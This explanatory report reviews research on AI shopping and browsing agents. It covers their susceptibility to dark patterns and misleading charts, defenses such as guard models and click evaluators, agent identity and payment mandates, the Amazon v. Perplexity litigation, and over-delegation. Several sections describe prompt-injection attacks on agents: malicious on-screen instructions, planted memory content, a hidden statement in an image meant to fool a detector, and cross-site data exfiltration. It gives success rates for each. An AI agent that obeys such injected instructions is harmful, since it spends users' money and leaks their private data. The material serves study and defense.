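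SusBench uses a browser extension to insert deceptive patterns into pages on 55 live websites, including Amazon, Starkbucks and Booking.com, while an agent or person works through one of 313 tasks. Of the 29 human participants, 25 believed that the patterns came from the websites themselves. Guo and colleagues detected no overall difference between the participants, who avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the five agents they tested, which avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The participants were young, well-educated and regular online shoppers, so other users might do worse.

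| Study | Test pages | What counts as falling for the pattern | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues | 600 generated tasks, 100 on copies of real sites | The pattern's outcome occurs, even if the task succeeds | 55–79% | 31–33% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | Four purpose-built sites | The action log meets the conditions set for that pattern | 12–72%, average 41% | No comparison |
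| Guo and colleagues | 55 live sites with inserted patterns | The agent takes the promoted option or leaves it in place; attempts with no response to the pattern do not count | 32–38% | 33% |

### Why the rates differ

People fell for about a third of the patterns in both DECEPTICON and SusBench. The agents did about as well as people in SusBench but much worse in DECEPTICON, and the choice of agents does not explain the difference.

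Both studies tested the computer-use agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offered to developers in 2025. On a sample of 60 DECEPTICON tasks, the patterns succeeded against Anthropic's agent in 46.6% of attempts and against OpenAI's in 41.7%. The SusBench rates are 37.6% and 36.3%, but they exclude attempts in which the agent did not respond to the pattern. On the DECEPTICON tasks, Anthropic's agent apparently neither completed the task nor triggered the pattern in 27.6% of attempts, and OpenAI's in 38.3%. Excluding those attempts raises the DECEPTICON rates to about 64% and 68%, so the same agents did far worse on the DECEPTICON tasks than on the SusBench tasks.

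The most likely reason is that the patterns require different decisions from the agent. Fake signs of popularity, the clearest case, succeeded in 60% to 94% of attempts in DECEPTICON but in only about 7% in SusBench. In SusBench's example, the claim of popularity accompanies a free trial that the user never requested, so the agent can decline it. In some DECEPTICON tasks, the agent must instead buy "the best" product. It has to choose something, and a claim that many people are buying one item looks like evidence for choosing it.

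Cuvin and colleagues' selection process may also have favored effective patterns, since they kept only 600 of 1,990 generated candidates. But they removed faulty, unsolvable or repetitive candidates, and the rates on copies of real websites were only slightly lower, so selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

SusBench's scoring rules also affect its results. In its example of hidden information, an agent fails if it never clicks the text that reveals the fee, even if it has not yet bought anything. This helps explain why agents avoided only 8% to 15% of hidden-information patterns and people only 18%. The OpenAI agent also often stopped to ask for confirmation, and an automated responder granted its requests for permission, some of which a real user might have refused.

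The benchmarks' results are much closer for extras that a site adds by default. In DECEPTICON, patterns that sneak in products or costs worked on agents in 50% to 86% of attempts and on people in 55%. In SusBench, preselected options worked on agents in 63% to 87% of attempts and on people in 56%. For anyone who plans to let an agent shop, this result is more reliable than any of the overall averages, which depend heavily on the mix of patterns.

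### Are more capable agents easier to deceive?

In DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. The patterns' success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.7% as the size of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL model increased from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, and from 37.6% to 71.2% when Gemini 2.5 Flash could use 16,384 tokens to reason instead of 256. Ersoy and colleagues also report that the agents best at completing tasks fell for the most patterns.

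One example suggests how extra reasoning could do harm. Gemini was asked to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged the agent to "secure" a particular model before it disappeared. When allowed little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. When allowed more, it also closed the pop-up, but later reconsidered the message as a possible sign that the product was worthwhile and bought it.

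But a weak agent can avoid a deceptive pattern by getting stuck. If it never reaches the checkout, the user doesn't pay for a warranty that the shop slipped into the basket. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed recordings of 50 attempts in which weaker agents failed the task but avoided the pattern. In most of them, the agent stalled or looped at an obstacle, or failed before the pattern could take effect; deliberate avoidance was less common.

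A fairer comparison leaves out the attempts in which the agent neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern. The last column of the table shows the TrickyArena results without those attempts, calculated from the published breakdown of outcomes.

| Agent | Fell for the pattern, all attempts | Neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern | Fell for the pattern, remaining attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
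| Skyvern | 72.3% | 11.7% | 82% |
| BrowserUse | 69.3% | 17.0% | 83% |
| DoBrowser | 46.2% | 37.5% | 74% |
| VisualWebArena | 31.4% | 55.7% | 71% |
| WebArena | 14.9% | 67.2% | 45% |
| Agent-E | 12.1% | 66.3% | 36% |

The correction removes much of VisualWebArena's apparent advantage, but WebArena and Agent-E still do better than the stronger agents. The published totals don't show whether these two agents resisted some patterns or mainly completed tasks in which the pattern was easy to bypass.

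The same correction removes most of the difference between models in DECEPTICON. Six openly available models fell for between 23% and 65% of the deceptive patterns, but the models with the lowest rates were also the ones that most often achieved nothing. Excluding the attempts in which a model achieved nothing puts all six rates between 67% and 78%.

The experiment on model size has the same problem. The smallest Qwen model succeeded at 11.7% of tasks and triggered the pattern in 38.5%, so at most 50.2% of its attempts reached either outcome. At least 77% of those (38.5 / 50.2) triggered the pattern, compared with at least 74% for the largest model. Both true shares could be higher, so the figures do not show that the larger model was easier to mislead in attempts that reached either outcome. For Gemini, the minimum share is 70% with little reasoning and 73% with the most.

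Other evidence counts against a simple link between capability and susceptibility. More reasoning did not change how often OpenAI's o3 fell for deceptive patterns, and its rate was the lowest of the six main agents in DECEPTICON. Ersoy and colleagues ran three of their agents with different models and found similar success rates of 65% to 69% on pages without deceptive patterns. When a pattern was present, the agents fell for it 66% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% with GPT-4o.

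These models are now old, but Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, tested 13 more recent ones in a way that separates susceptibility to misleading charts from lack of skill. They built 140 pairs of web tasks, such as deciding which region should receive priority. The two tasks in each pair were identical except for one chart, which was accurate in one version and misleading in the other. Average success fell from 77.4% with accurate charts to 43.2% with misleading ones. Of the tasks that a model solved with the accurate chart, it failed an average of 48.9% with the misleading one. In 89% of these failures, the agent made the specific wrong choice that the chart suggested.

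Skill with accurate charts did not predict resistance to misleading ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved 83.6% of the tasks with accurate charts, but when the charts were misleading, GPT-5.5 failed 59% of those tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 60.7% with accurate charts, yet its failure rate with misleading ones was 43.5%, lower than Claude Opus 4.7's 48.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate, at 40.3%.

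Greater capability has not reliably protected agents, but there is little sign that it worsens their judgment, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Cuvin and colleagues make. A more capable agent can still cost its user more money because it reaches the checkout more often.

### Pop-ups and instructions on the screen

Before these benchmarks appeared, Yanzhe Zhang, Tao Yu and Diyi Yang showed in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (2024) that agents often click pop-ups that people would normally ignore. Cuvin and colleagues attribute this to the agents' strong tendency to follow instructions, especially official-sounding ones.

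Later agents did better with the ordinary pop-up advertisements in SusBench, although these are a milder test because their designers did not aim them at agents. The three agents that received both a screenshot and the page's structure avoided 93% to 100% of them. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents, which received only screenshots, avoided 65.5%, compared with 86.2% for people. On the UPS website, for example, the software that supplied the page's structure drew a box around a pop-up's hard-to-see close button, which probably helped the agent find it.

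The boxes could also hide a warning. On the Starbucks website, a fake button with a small "Advertisement" label above it resembled the checkout button. The software drew a box around the button but left out the label. Agents that received only screenshots avoided 84% of such disguised advertisements, while the others avoided 45% to 69%. These comparisons rest on about 30 tasks per pattern, and no difference between individual agents on a single pattern was statistically significant. The results still suggest that software that selects parts of the page for the model should keep labels with the buttons they describe.

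Several pop-ups together can cause mistakes that none of them causes alone. In a case described by Ersoy and colleagues, the agent BrowserUse had to retrieve the first sentence of a news article. It ignored an advertisement asking for political donations when this was the only deceptive pattern on the site, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups also appeared during the task. The agent was working from the page's text and could operate elements behind open windows, so it opened several windows and clicked among them without a clear plan. This was one of only two such cases the researchers examined in detail, but it shows that tests of single patterns can miss failures on cluttered pages.

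Visible instructions can lead to more serious harm than an unwanted purchase. The benchmark *VPI-Bench* tests agents on interactive versions of five widely used platforms. Each of its 306 test cases displays a malicious instruction meant to make the agent take an unauthorized action or leak private information. Attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against computer-use agents, which had full access to the system, and up to 100% of the time against agents confined to a browser. Both figures are maximums for particular platforms, so they cannot be compared with the averages from DECEPTICON or SusBench. The discussion of testing before deployment covers developers' own, more recent results for newer models.

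### What the defenses gain and cost

A defense against deceptive patterns can fail by missing a pattern or by making the agent so cautious that it no longer completes the task. The second failure is easy to overlook because an agent that does nothing also avoids being deceived.

#### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defense is to warn the agent. Cuvin and colleagues added definitions and examples of deceptive patterns to the agent's instructions, which reduced the patterns' success by an average of 12%. Task success also rose, from 23.4% to 42.6%. An agent that falls for a pattern often misses the user's goal as well, so the warning did not force a tradeoff between safety and task completion in this test. It worked best against false urgency and claims of popularity, which are easy to recognize.

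An agent can recognize a deceptive interface and still fall for it. In one case, a site asked whether the user opposed "not allowing" it to share personal information. The agent identified the double negative as deceptive, correctly inferred that the user would not want to share the information, and then chose the answer that allowed it. Agents can also miss much more obvious signs. When the researchers told one model that it was visiting a website whose address made the attempt to trick it explicit, the deceptive patterns succeeded 65.0% of the time, about the same as with an ordinary shopping address.

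More specific warnings help more but are harder to provide. In a small test with two scenarios, Ersoy and colleagues compared a general warning, a list of possible patterns, and precise instructions for avoiding the pattern on that page. The precise instructions worked best, but agents still fell for the pattern 43.0% of the time. Writing such instructions also requires knowing the trap in advance.

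When Li and colleagues gave six recent models a general warning, average success with misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% with accurate charts. GPT-5.5 improved considerably, but several models barely changed or got worse. A more formal set of instructions for verifying charts, tested with GPT-5.4 on the 140 misleading tasks, fixed 20 failures and caused 17 new ones.

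#### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that examines the page and points out deceptive elements to the agent. In DECEPTICON, adding one reduced the patterns' success by an average of 28.6% and raised task success to 58.3%, better than a warning alone on both counts. But DECEPTICON assumed a perfect detector and always gave the agent advice for the correct type of pattern. The result therefore estimates how much agents gain from accurate advice. A real guard would miss some patterns and raise false alarms on harmless pages.

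Some of the advice would also be costly outside the test. The agent was told to respond to false urgency, such as a countdown, by choosing any other item. This works when the countdown is on the wrong product, as it would be on a page designed to mislead. In a real shop, the countdown might be on the cheapest item that meets the user's requirements, and the agent would then pay more to avoid it.

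Agents still had substantial problems even when detection was perfect. Agents with the guard did worse on misdirection, such as confusing wording, than agents with only a warning. They also improved less on patterns that take several steps to avoid. For example, an agent may know that a subscription is difficult to cancel and still fail to work out how to cancel it.

#### Training a model to judge clicks

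Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained a separate model to judge each click before it happens. This model receives the screenshot, the task and the proposed click, and classifies the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive. The click goes ahead only if it is classified as legitimate. Otherwise, the agent has to try something else.

Training has two stages. In the first, the evaluator makes a judgment with a confidence γ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward R:

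R = γ if the judgment is correct, and R = −α · ω · γ if it is wrong.

The factor α adjusts the penalty for ambiguous cases, such as clicks near the edge of a button. The weight ω reflects how serious the mistake is: 1 for blocking a legitimate click and 10 for approving a deceptive one. Without this weighting, the evaluator approved 27.53% of deceptive clicks, compared with 9.75% with it. In the second stage, another model summarizes the evaluator's remaining mistakes as written guidance, which becomes part of the evaluator's instructions.

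The most informative results come from UI-TARS, an open model trained to operate interfaces. Without the defense, it completed 43.5% of 200 test tasks and was misled by a deceptive element in 23.5%.

| Protection for UI-TARS | Tasks completed | Fell for a deceptive element |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| Small evaluator | 35.5% | 0% |
| Larger evaluator | 58.0% | 1.5% |

The small evaluator stopped every deceptive click, but it was so cautious that the agent completed fewer tasks. The larger one reduced deceptive clicks and increased completed tasks. Anyone who adopts such a defense should therefore test their agent and evaluator together.

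Task completion rose much more for the other two agents in the study, but little of this gain came from avoiding deception, since they had fallen for deceptive elements in only 2% and 4% of tasks. One of them, GLM-4.6V-Flash, had mostly clicked on parts of the page that did nothing, and the evaluator helped by rejecting those clicks as well as deceptive ones. Zhang and colleagues also gave the written guidance to a commercial model without training it further. Its rate of deceptive failures fell from 25.0% to 19.4%, and its success rate rose from 54.1% to 62.5%.

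These figures warrant caution. The tests used static screenshots, so they do not show whether the evaluator can follow a trap across several pages. The paper also gives a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of 16 to 29 steps for the unprotected agents, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Judging clicks one at a time is also poorly suited to preselected extras, where the harm comes from a click that the agent doesn't make. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to reject a click on an ordinary checkout button because the agent had left an option selected on an earlier page.

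#### Repairing the page

Another approach is to remove the deception before anyone reads the page. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAgent, a system that sits between the browser and the web. It explores a site by imitating a user, detects patterns that threaten privacy, and delivers a repaired version of the page. It can only add a warning, highlight important links, block content, set cookie preferences automatically, or clean up the interface. DPAgent is limited to these five repairs because unrestricted editing could break the page or remove something the site is legally entitled to display.

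DPAgent repaired 89.7% of the patterns it correctly detected. The repair rate for all patterns must be lower, because detection was imperfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed patterns and false alarms) of 0.82. If DPAgent detected about 82% of the patterns, it would have repaired roughly 74% of all patterns.

Shi and colleagues designed the system to protect people's privacy, and its benefits for agents are less certain. Blocking a deceptive element or setting cookie preferences should help an agent as much as a person. A warning or a highlighted link only gives the agent more information, and the results for warnings in prompts suggest that more information is often not enough. A system that rewrites pages must also read them, including the user's bank and email pages, so the user has to trust it too.

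Attackers can also target the detector. Shi and colleagues describe a cookie banner that looks normal to a person but contains a false statement, hidden in the image's transparency layer, that all cookies are strictly necessary. A model that reads the statement may accept it and leave the banner alone. DPAgent includes a filter for this kind of manipulation, but whenever a defense relies on a model to interpret the page, the page's author may be able to mislead that model too.

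For purchases, a simpler check could compare the items, quantities and total price in the basket with the user's request before payment, and stop the purchase if they differ. Because it wouldn't need to interpret the page's design, this check would catch preselected shipping or a hidden subscription that appears in the basket, however the site presented it. It would not catch charges that begin later or a poor choice between two products that both fit the request.

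## Telling the agent's actions from the user's

A basket check can stop a wrong purchase before payment, but if one goes through, someone has to work out who made it, and the records may not show this. Identity ambiguity means that a service or log cannot distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. It arises when an agent works in the user's session, because the session identifies the account, not who is operating it.

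### One purchase in four logs

Suppose Dana, an office manager, asks an agent to order a desk chair for no more than $300. The agent runs as a browser extension on her work laptop. She logged in to an office-supply shop that morning, and the shop has the company's card on file. The agent orders a chair for $480. The table shows what each organization's log would typically contain.

| Log | What it records | Why it doesn't settle who clicked |
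|---|---|---|
| Shop | Dana's account and session, the laptop's network address, the browser type, the pages requested and the order | All of this would be the same if Dana had clicked |
| Bank | The card, the shop, the amount, the time and the result of any identity check | The bank never receives the clicks |
| Employer | Dana's morning login and the laptop's connections to the shop and the AI company | The agent was running, but Dana could have used the browser at the same time |
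| AI company | Dana's request, the screenshots and the clicks the model requested | The shop and the bank have no access to this log and cannot easily verify it |

The AI company's log is the best evidence of who clicked, because it can show that the model requested a click on the order button at a particular second. But the company may have an interest in the outcome of a dispute. If the log is on Dana's laptop instead, anyone who controls the laptop might edit it. A missing entry doesn't prove that Dana clicked, since the log may be incomplete.

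Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the activity of an agent from the AI company Perplexity from a human customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The agent, called the Assistant, is part of Perplexity's Comet browser. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions back, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The user's own browser requests the pages from Amazon.

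When an agent uses a remote browser, its requests come from the AI company's network instead of Dana's laptop. That suggests an agent may be involved but doesn't show who made a given click. Dana might have taken over the remote browser to enter her password and then pressed the order button herself.

### Disputes, fraud checks and investigations

If Dana's employer disputes the $480 charge, at least four explanations fit the shop's and the bank's records. Dana may have bought the chair herself and changed her mind, the agent may have misread the price, a malicious page may have manipulated the agent, or a thief may have copied the session from her laptop. A customer would struggle to prove that the agent made the purchase, and could also falsely blame an agent that was not running.

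Proving that the agent clicked would not settle who should pay. US credit card rules define use of a card as unauthorized if someone other than the cardholder uses it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. The agent had permission to buy a chair, but not this one. It is also unclear how a rule about a "person" applies to software.

Agents also complicate fraud detection. Shops and banks look for signs that someone other than the customer is using an account, such as an unfamiliar device, an unusual location or automated mouse movements. An agent in Dana's browser has the right device and location but may move the mouse like a bot. An agent in a remote browser may also appear to be on a new device in a distant data center, as a thief with a stolen session might. If a shop blocks such activity, it will turn away customers who use agents, but allowing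 it means ignoring a signal that could expose a thief.

After an attack, investigators need to know what the agent read before it acted. Jones and colleagues warn that a manipulated agent's actions look legitimate and that audit systems record no evidence of the manipulation. Their clickjacking test used a simulated payment, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show what a real bank would have recorded.

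The ambiguity also makes recovery harder. If the agent shared Dana's session, her employer may have to review everything done through her account during the period, and ending the session would log out both of them. Keeping the agent's screenshots would make the review easier, but they could include Dana's private messages and customers' details, which the employer would then have to protect.

### Four ways to identify the agent

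The remedies differ in what they prove and who can check the proof. Two also require the agent to stop using the user's ordinary session.

| Remedy | What it can prove | To whom | Does it work in the user's ordinary session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The agent's account acted | The service and whoever can read its logs | No |
| Delegated token | A trusted server authorized this agent to act for this user | The service that accepts the token | No |
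| Signed web request | The holder of a particular key signed the request | The website | Yes, if the browser can mark the agent's requests |
| Signed payment mandate | The user's key approved a basket or a set of limits | The shop and the companies that process the payment | Yes, if the checkout supports it |

#### Separate accounts and delegated tokens

Giving the agent a separate account requires no new technology. Dana's employer could give the agent its own login at the office-supply shop, and the order would then appear under that login. If several employees shared the agent's account, though, the log would no longer show who had asked for the chair, so each employee's agent would need its own account. This is practical for business software that supports many users, but a consumer shop may offer only one login per customer.

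A program can present a credential called a token instead of the user's password, and a delegated token can identify both the user and the agent. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for tokens, has included a method for this called Token Exchange since 2020. The token can name the agent as acting on Dana's behalf, so the shop can record both names with the order.

The standard is finished, but a computer-use agent normally works by clicking in a browser, which sends the session's cookie rather than a token that names the agent. The shop would have to offer a separate interface that accepts such tokens. Tokens can also limit what the agent may do and for how long, which the next section covers.

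#### Signed web requests

Websites have traditionally identified programs by the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot gives its name. Anyone can copy that text. Web Bot Auth, a proposal for signing automated web requests, replaces the claim with something a website can check. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol, which works roughly as follows:

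1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard web address.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of each request with the private key. It also adds a header, called Signature-Agent, that indicates where to find the directory.
3. The website retrieves the public key and checks the signature. Someone without the private key cannot produce a valid one.

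Web Bot Auth was still a draft in September 2026. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, first submitted it as an individual proposal. The last version of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), from March, had no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. By September, an IETF working group was developing the protocol.

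Signing is harder when the agent shares the user's browser. Pages send many requests on their own, for instance to refresh a price, and the user may be clicking in another tab. The browser would have to work out which requests came from the agent's actions and sign only those. If the private key is on the user's computer, malicious software might use it to sign other requests, but if the key stays on the AI company's servers, the browser must contact them for each signature.

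A missing signature does not show who acted, because the request may come from a person, an agent whose maker has not adopted the protocol, or an attacker posing as a person.

#### Signed payment mandates

Google launched the open Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses three kinds of mandate, which are signed records of what the user authorized. When the user is present, a cart mandate records their approval of a specific basket and price. When the user is away, an intent mandate records instructions they gave in advance, such as a type of product and a spending limit. The card network and the bank can see from the third kind, a payment mandate, that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

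For Dana's order, a cart mandate would be far more useful than a signed web request because it would record which chair she approved. If it was the $480 chair, the bank would have evidence against her employer's claim, and if it was a $300 chair, the mandate would show that the order didn't match her approval. An intent mandate with a $300 limit would also expose the overspending, provided the shop or the payment companies checked the order against it.

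The card networks have introduced their own schemes for identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them special payment tokens in place of the card number, so the network can recognize their purchases. Visa followed in October 2025 with the Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses signed web requests to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots. Both the agent and the checkout must support the scheme, so a computer-use agent that pays with a saved card at an ordinary checkout produces none of this evidence.

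#### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in the early stages of studying how to identify agents and control their authority. In February, it published a draft concept paper for comment, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

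NIST has since released a summary of the comments. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST says it will publish further resources and review feedback on a rolling basis. In a post based on the comments, it notes that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades and warns against returning to outdated security practices. An agent that borrows an employee's session recreates the old problem of several people sharing one login. NIST's project is aimed at businesses, so it may help Dana's employer sooner than it helps someone shopping at home.

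### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that someone with access to a key signed particular data, but not that the user wanted the result. If Operator had signed its web requests in Jones and colleagues' blog-page test, the payment site would have received a valid signature with the unwanted payment. Investigators could then have traced the click to the agent, but the signature would not have stopped it.

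An agent that obeys a malicious comment through prompt injection still signs its requests with the same key, so a site that trusts every request from a well-known agent may be easier to attack through that agent. When a request has a valid agent signature, the site should keep its usual checks and also apply rules designed for agents, such as requiring a fresh approval for payments.

Mandates are better evidence of the user's wishes because the user's own key signs the terms. But an intent mandate leaves the choice of product to the agent. The flower order described earlier, with its preselected bouquet and shipping, would have complied with an intent mandate if the total had been within the user's limit, even though the user wanted something cheaper. A cart mandate would include the bouquet and the shipping, but it is not proof that the user noticed them before approving. Its value as evidence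 also depends on whether the approval screen matches the order that goes through, a problem covered in a later section.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's suit against Perplexity is the most prominent legal dispute over agents that do not identify themselves. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for example in a user-agent string, and allow them to visit only the public parts of its site. Cooley reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity's Comet browser broke both rules by using customers' logged-in accounts without identifying itself.

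According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon introduced a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Amazon sued that November. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts while the case continued. The court found that the agent needed Amazon's authorization even if the customers had given theirs.

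The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on August 4, 2026. The main question was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning:

1. The law applies to a person who intentionally enters a computer system without authorization.
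2. The Assistant is a software tool, not a person.
3. Perplexity's servers send instructions to the user's computer and do not communicate directly with Amazon's.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon's claim under California's equivalent law was likely to fail for the same reason. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

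The ruling answers only a legal question about access, so Dana's shop still couldn't tell whether she or the agent ordered the chair. It also doesn't establish who pays for an agent's mistake, since the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims. The ruling also depends on how Comet works. Cooley notes that the result could differ if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website. An agent in a remote browser run by the AI company might be such a case.

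On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

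In the latest ruling, reported on December 1, 2026, the district judge dismissed some of Amazon's amended suit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, so Amazon still has to prove those claims.

### Should an agent have to identify itself?

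Amazon argues that shopping agents are businesses that should deal openly with other businesses. In September 2026, it blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and compared such agents to food delivery apps that take orders on behalf of restaurants. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

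Security is a good reason to disclose that an agent is acting. A shop that knows can require approval for a large order, keep better records and avoid mistaking the agent for a thief. But the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm to customers comparatively weak and abstract.

The opposing view is that an agent acting on a user's instructions is part of the user's software. Rijo reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a traditional browser, and Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court did not decide which comparison was better. The digital rights group EFF supported Perplexity in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla and three other organizations.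 After the ruling, EFF endorsed the court's view that users operate the tool.

If an agent is treated as the user, the user may have to answer for what it does. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that those terms bind the customers who deploy agents, not Perplexity, and says that Amazon suspended customers' accounts at first but later reversed that decision. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users.

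The practical objection to disclosure is that a site can use it to exclude agents. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a site's decision not to deal with them, and that decision is easier to enforce against an agent that operates openly. Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising revenue this year at nearly $84 billion, and agents could buy products without the customer seeing the ads. Amazon also offers its own shopping assistant. By contrast, Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have welcomed outside agents, so an agent may lose little by disclosing itself on their sites.

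Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what sites may do with the information. A tamper-evident log that the user produces only in a dispute would help establish who acted, without giving shops a signal they could use to block agents. It would not help shops detect fraud, because they have to decide whether to accept an order during the purchase. For fraud detection, the agent has to identify itself at that point, and users will have little reason to want this if shops usually respond by turning their agents away.

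## Limiting what the agent may do with the user's accounts

A record of who acted helps after a bad purchase, but the size of the loss depends on what the agent was able to do. Over-delegation means that an agent gets or keeps more authority than its task needs. It may be able to reach too many accounts, take too many kinds of action, use too much money or data, or keep its access for too long. Dana's agent had too much authority in all four ways when it ordered her desk chair.

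| Dimension | What the chair order needed | What the agent had in Dana's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The office-supply shop | Every account where Dana was logged in, such as her email and the company's files |
| Actions | Search, fill a basket and pay | Almost anything Dana could do, including changing the delivery address |
| Money and data | $300 and a delivery address | All the credit on the company card and everything Dana could read |
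| Time | A few minutes | Until each session ended |

### How an agent gets too much authority

An agent often gets broad access to a user's accounts without anyone deciding to grant it, because it inherits the user's logged-in sessions, and a session normally covers everything the account can do. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied seven browsers with built-in or added agents and found that every agent received web pages as the logged-in user would see them. Access to a user's email can also let the agent into other accounts, because many services send password resets and login codes by email.

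An agent can also keep its access to the user's accounts after the task that required it is finished. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, the user had to switch on logged-in browsing, but the setting then stayed on. If someone switched it on to order a chair, it would still be on when they later asked the agent to summarize an unfamiliar website.

Some agents keep a memory of earlier conversations, and the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab reports that malicious content planted in memory files can affect current and future sessions. An agent might read the content when it has no access to anything valuable, then act on it a week later while logged in to the user's bank account.

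An agent can also pass its authority to a second agent. If it starts a helper in the same browser, the helper gets the same logged-in sessions. If it asks a shop's own assistant to do something, that assistant may already have access to the user's account there. A restriction built into the first agent does not apply to the second, so a ban on purchases is reliable only if the shop, the bank or the card enforces it.

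Delegated tokens, described in the previous section, can limit what an agent does with the user's accounts. A token can list permitted actions, such as reading a calendar, and carry an expiry time. The service rejects requests outside those limits. An agent that hands part of its task to a helper can obtain a narrower token for that helper. The session cookie in an ordinary browser doesn't let the user or the agent set such limits.

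### Carrying data from one site to another

Browsers have long had a rule that keeps websites apart. The same-origin policy prevents a script on one site from reading data that belongs to another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next. An origin consists of three parts of a page's address:

o(w) = (scheme, host name, port)

The scheme is the protocol, such as HTTP or its encrypted version, HTTPS. The host name identifies the site, and the port number identifies a service on it. When a script on page k tries to read data from page s, the browser allows it only if the two pages have the same origin, o(k) = o(s). Two product pages in the same shop normally pass this test, but the HTTP and HTTPS versions of one page fail it because their schemes differ.

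The browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts but doesn't stop users from moving data between sites. When Dana copies an address from her email into a shop's order form, she has decided to share it. An agent can read the email, keep the contents in its record of the task and type them into another site without any such decision, and the browser treats this as ordinary user input.

An attacker may use prompt injection in a page to get the agent to copy private data from another site, or to act on another site where the user is logged in. In both cases, the agent is a confused deputy, crossing a boundary between sites that the attacker's own script could not cross.

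Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured the first kind of attack. In each test, the agent completed a harmless task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. It then visited a second page, where an attacker had placed instructions to disclose that information. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page.

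Atlas, running GPT-5.5, disclosed the data in 99 of 150 attempts, according to a count of the published results. When the second page imitated Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, Atlas disclosed the data in 29 of 30 attempts. When it imitated GitHub, where the attacker could only post content, Atlas did so in 12 of 30. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, disclosed data on Reddit-style pages in 3% to 42% of attempts, depending on the type of private data. When the researchers used software to refine the malicious text, the rates rose to between 31% and 73%.

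These pages were mostly synthetic, and the tests always gave the agent something private to disclose, so the figures do not measure how often data leaks in ordinary use. They do suggest that starting a new conversation before moving from a bank to an unfamiliar site is a simple precaution, because the bank details should then no longer be in the agent's record. This works only if the product does not share memory between conversations, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Chrome with Gemini and Perplexity's Comet did share it.

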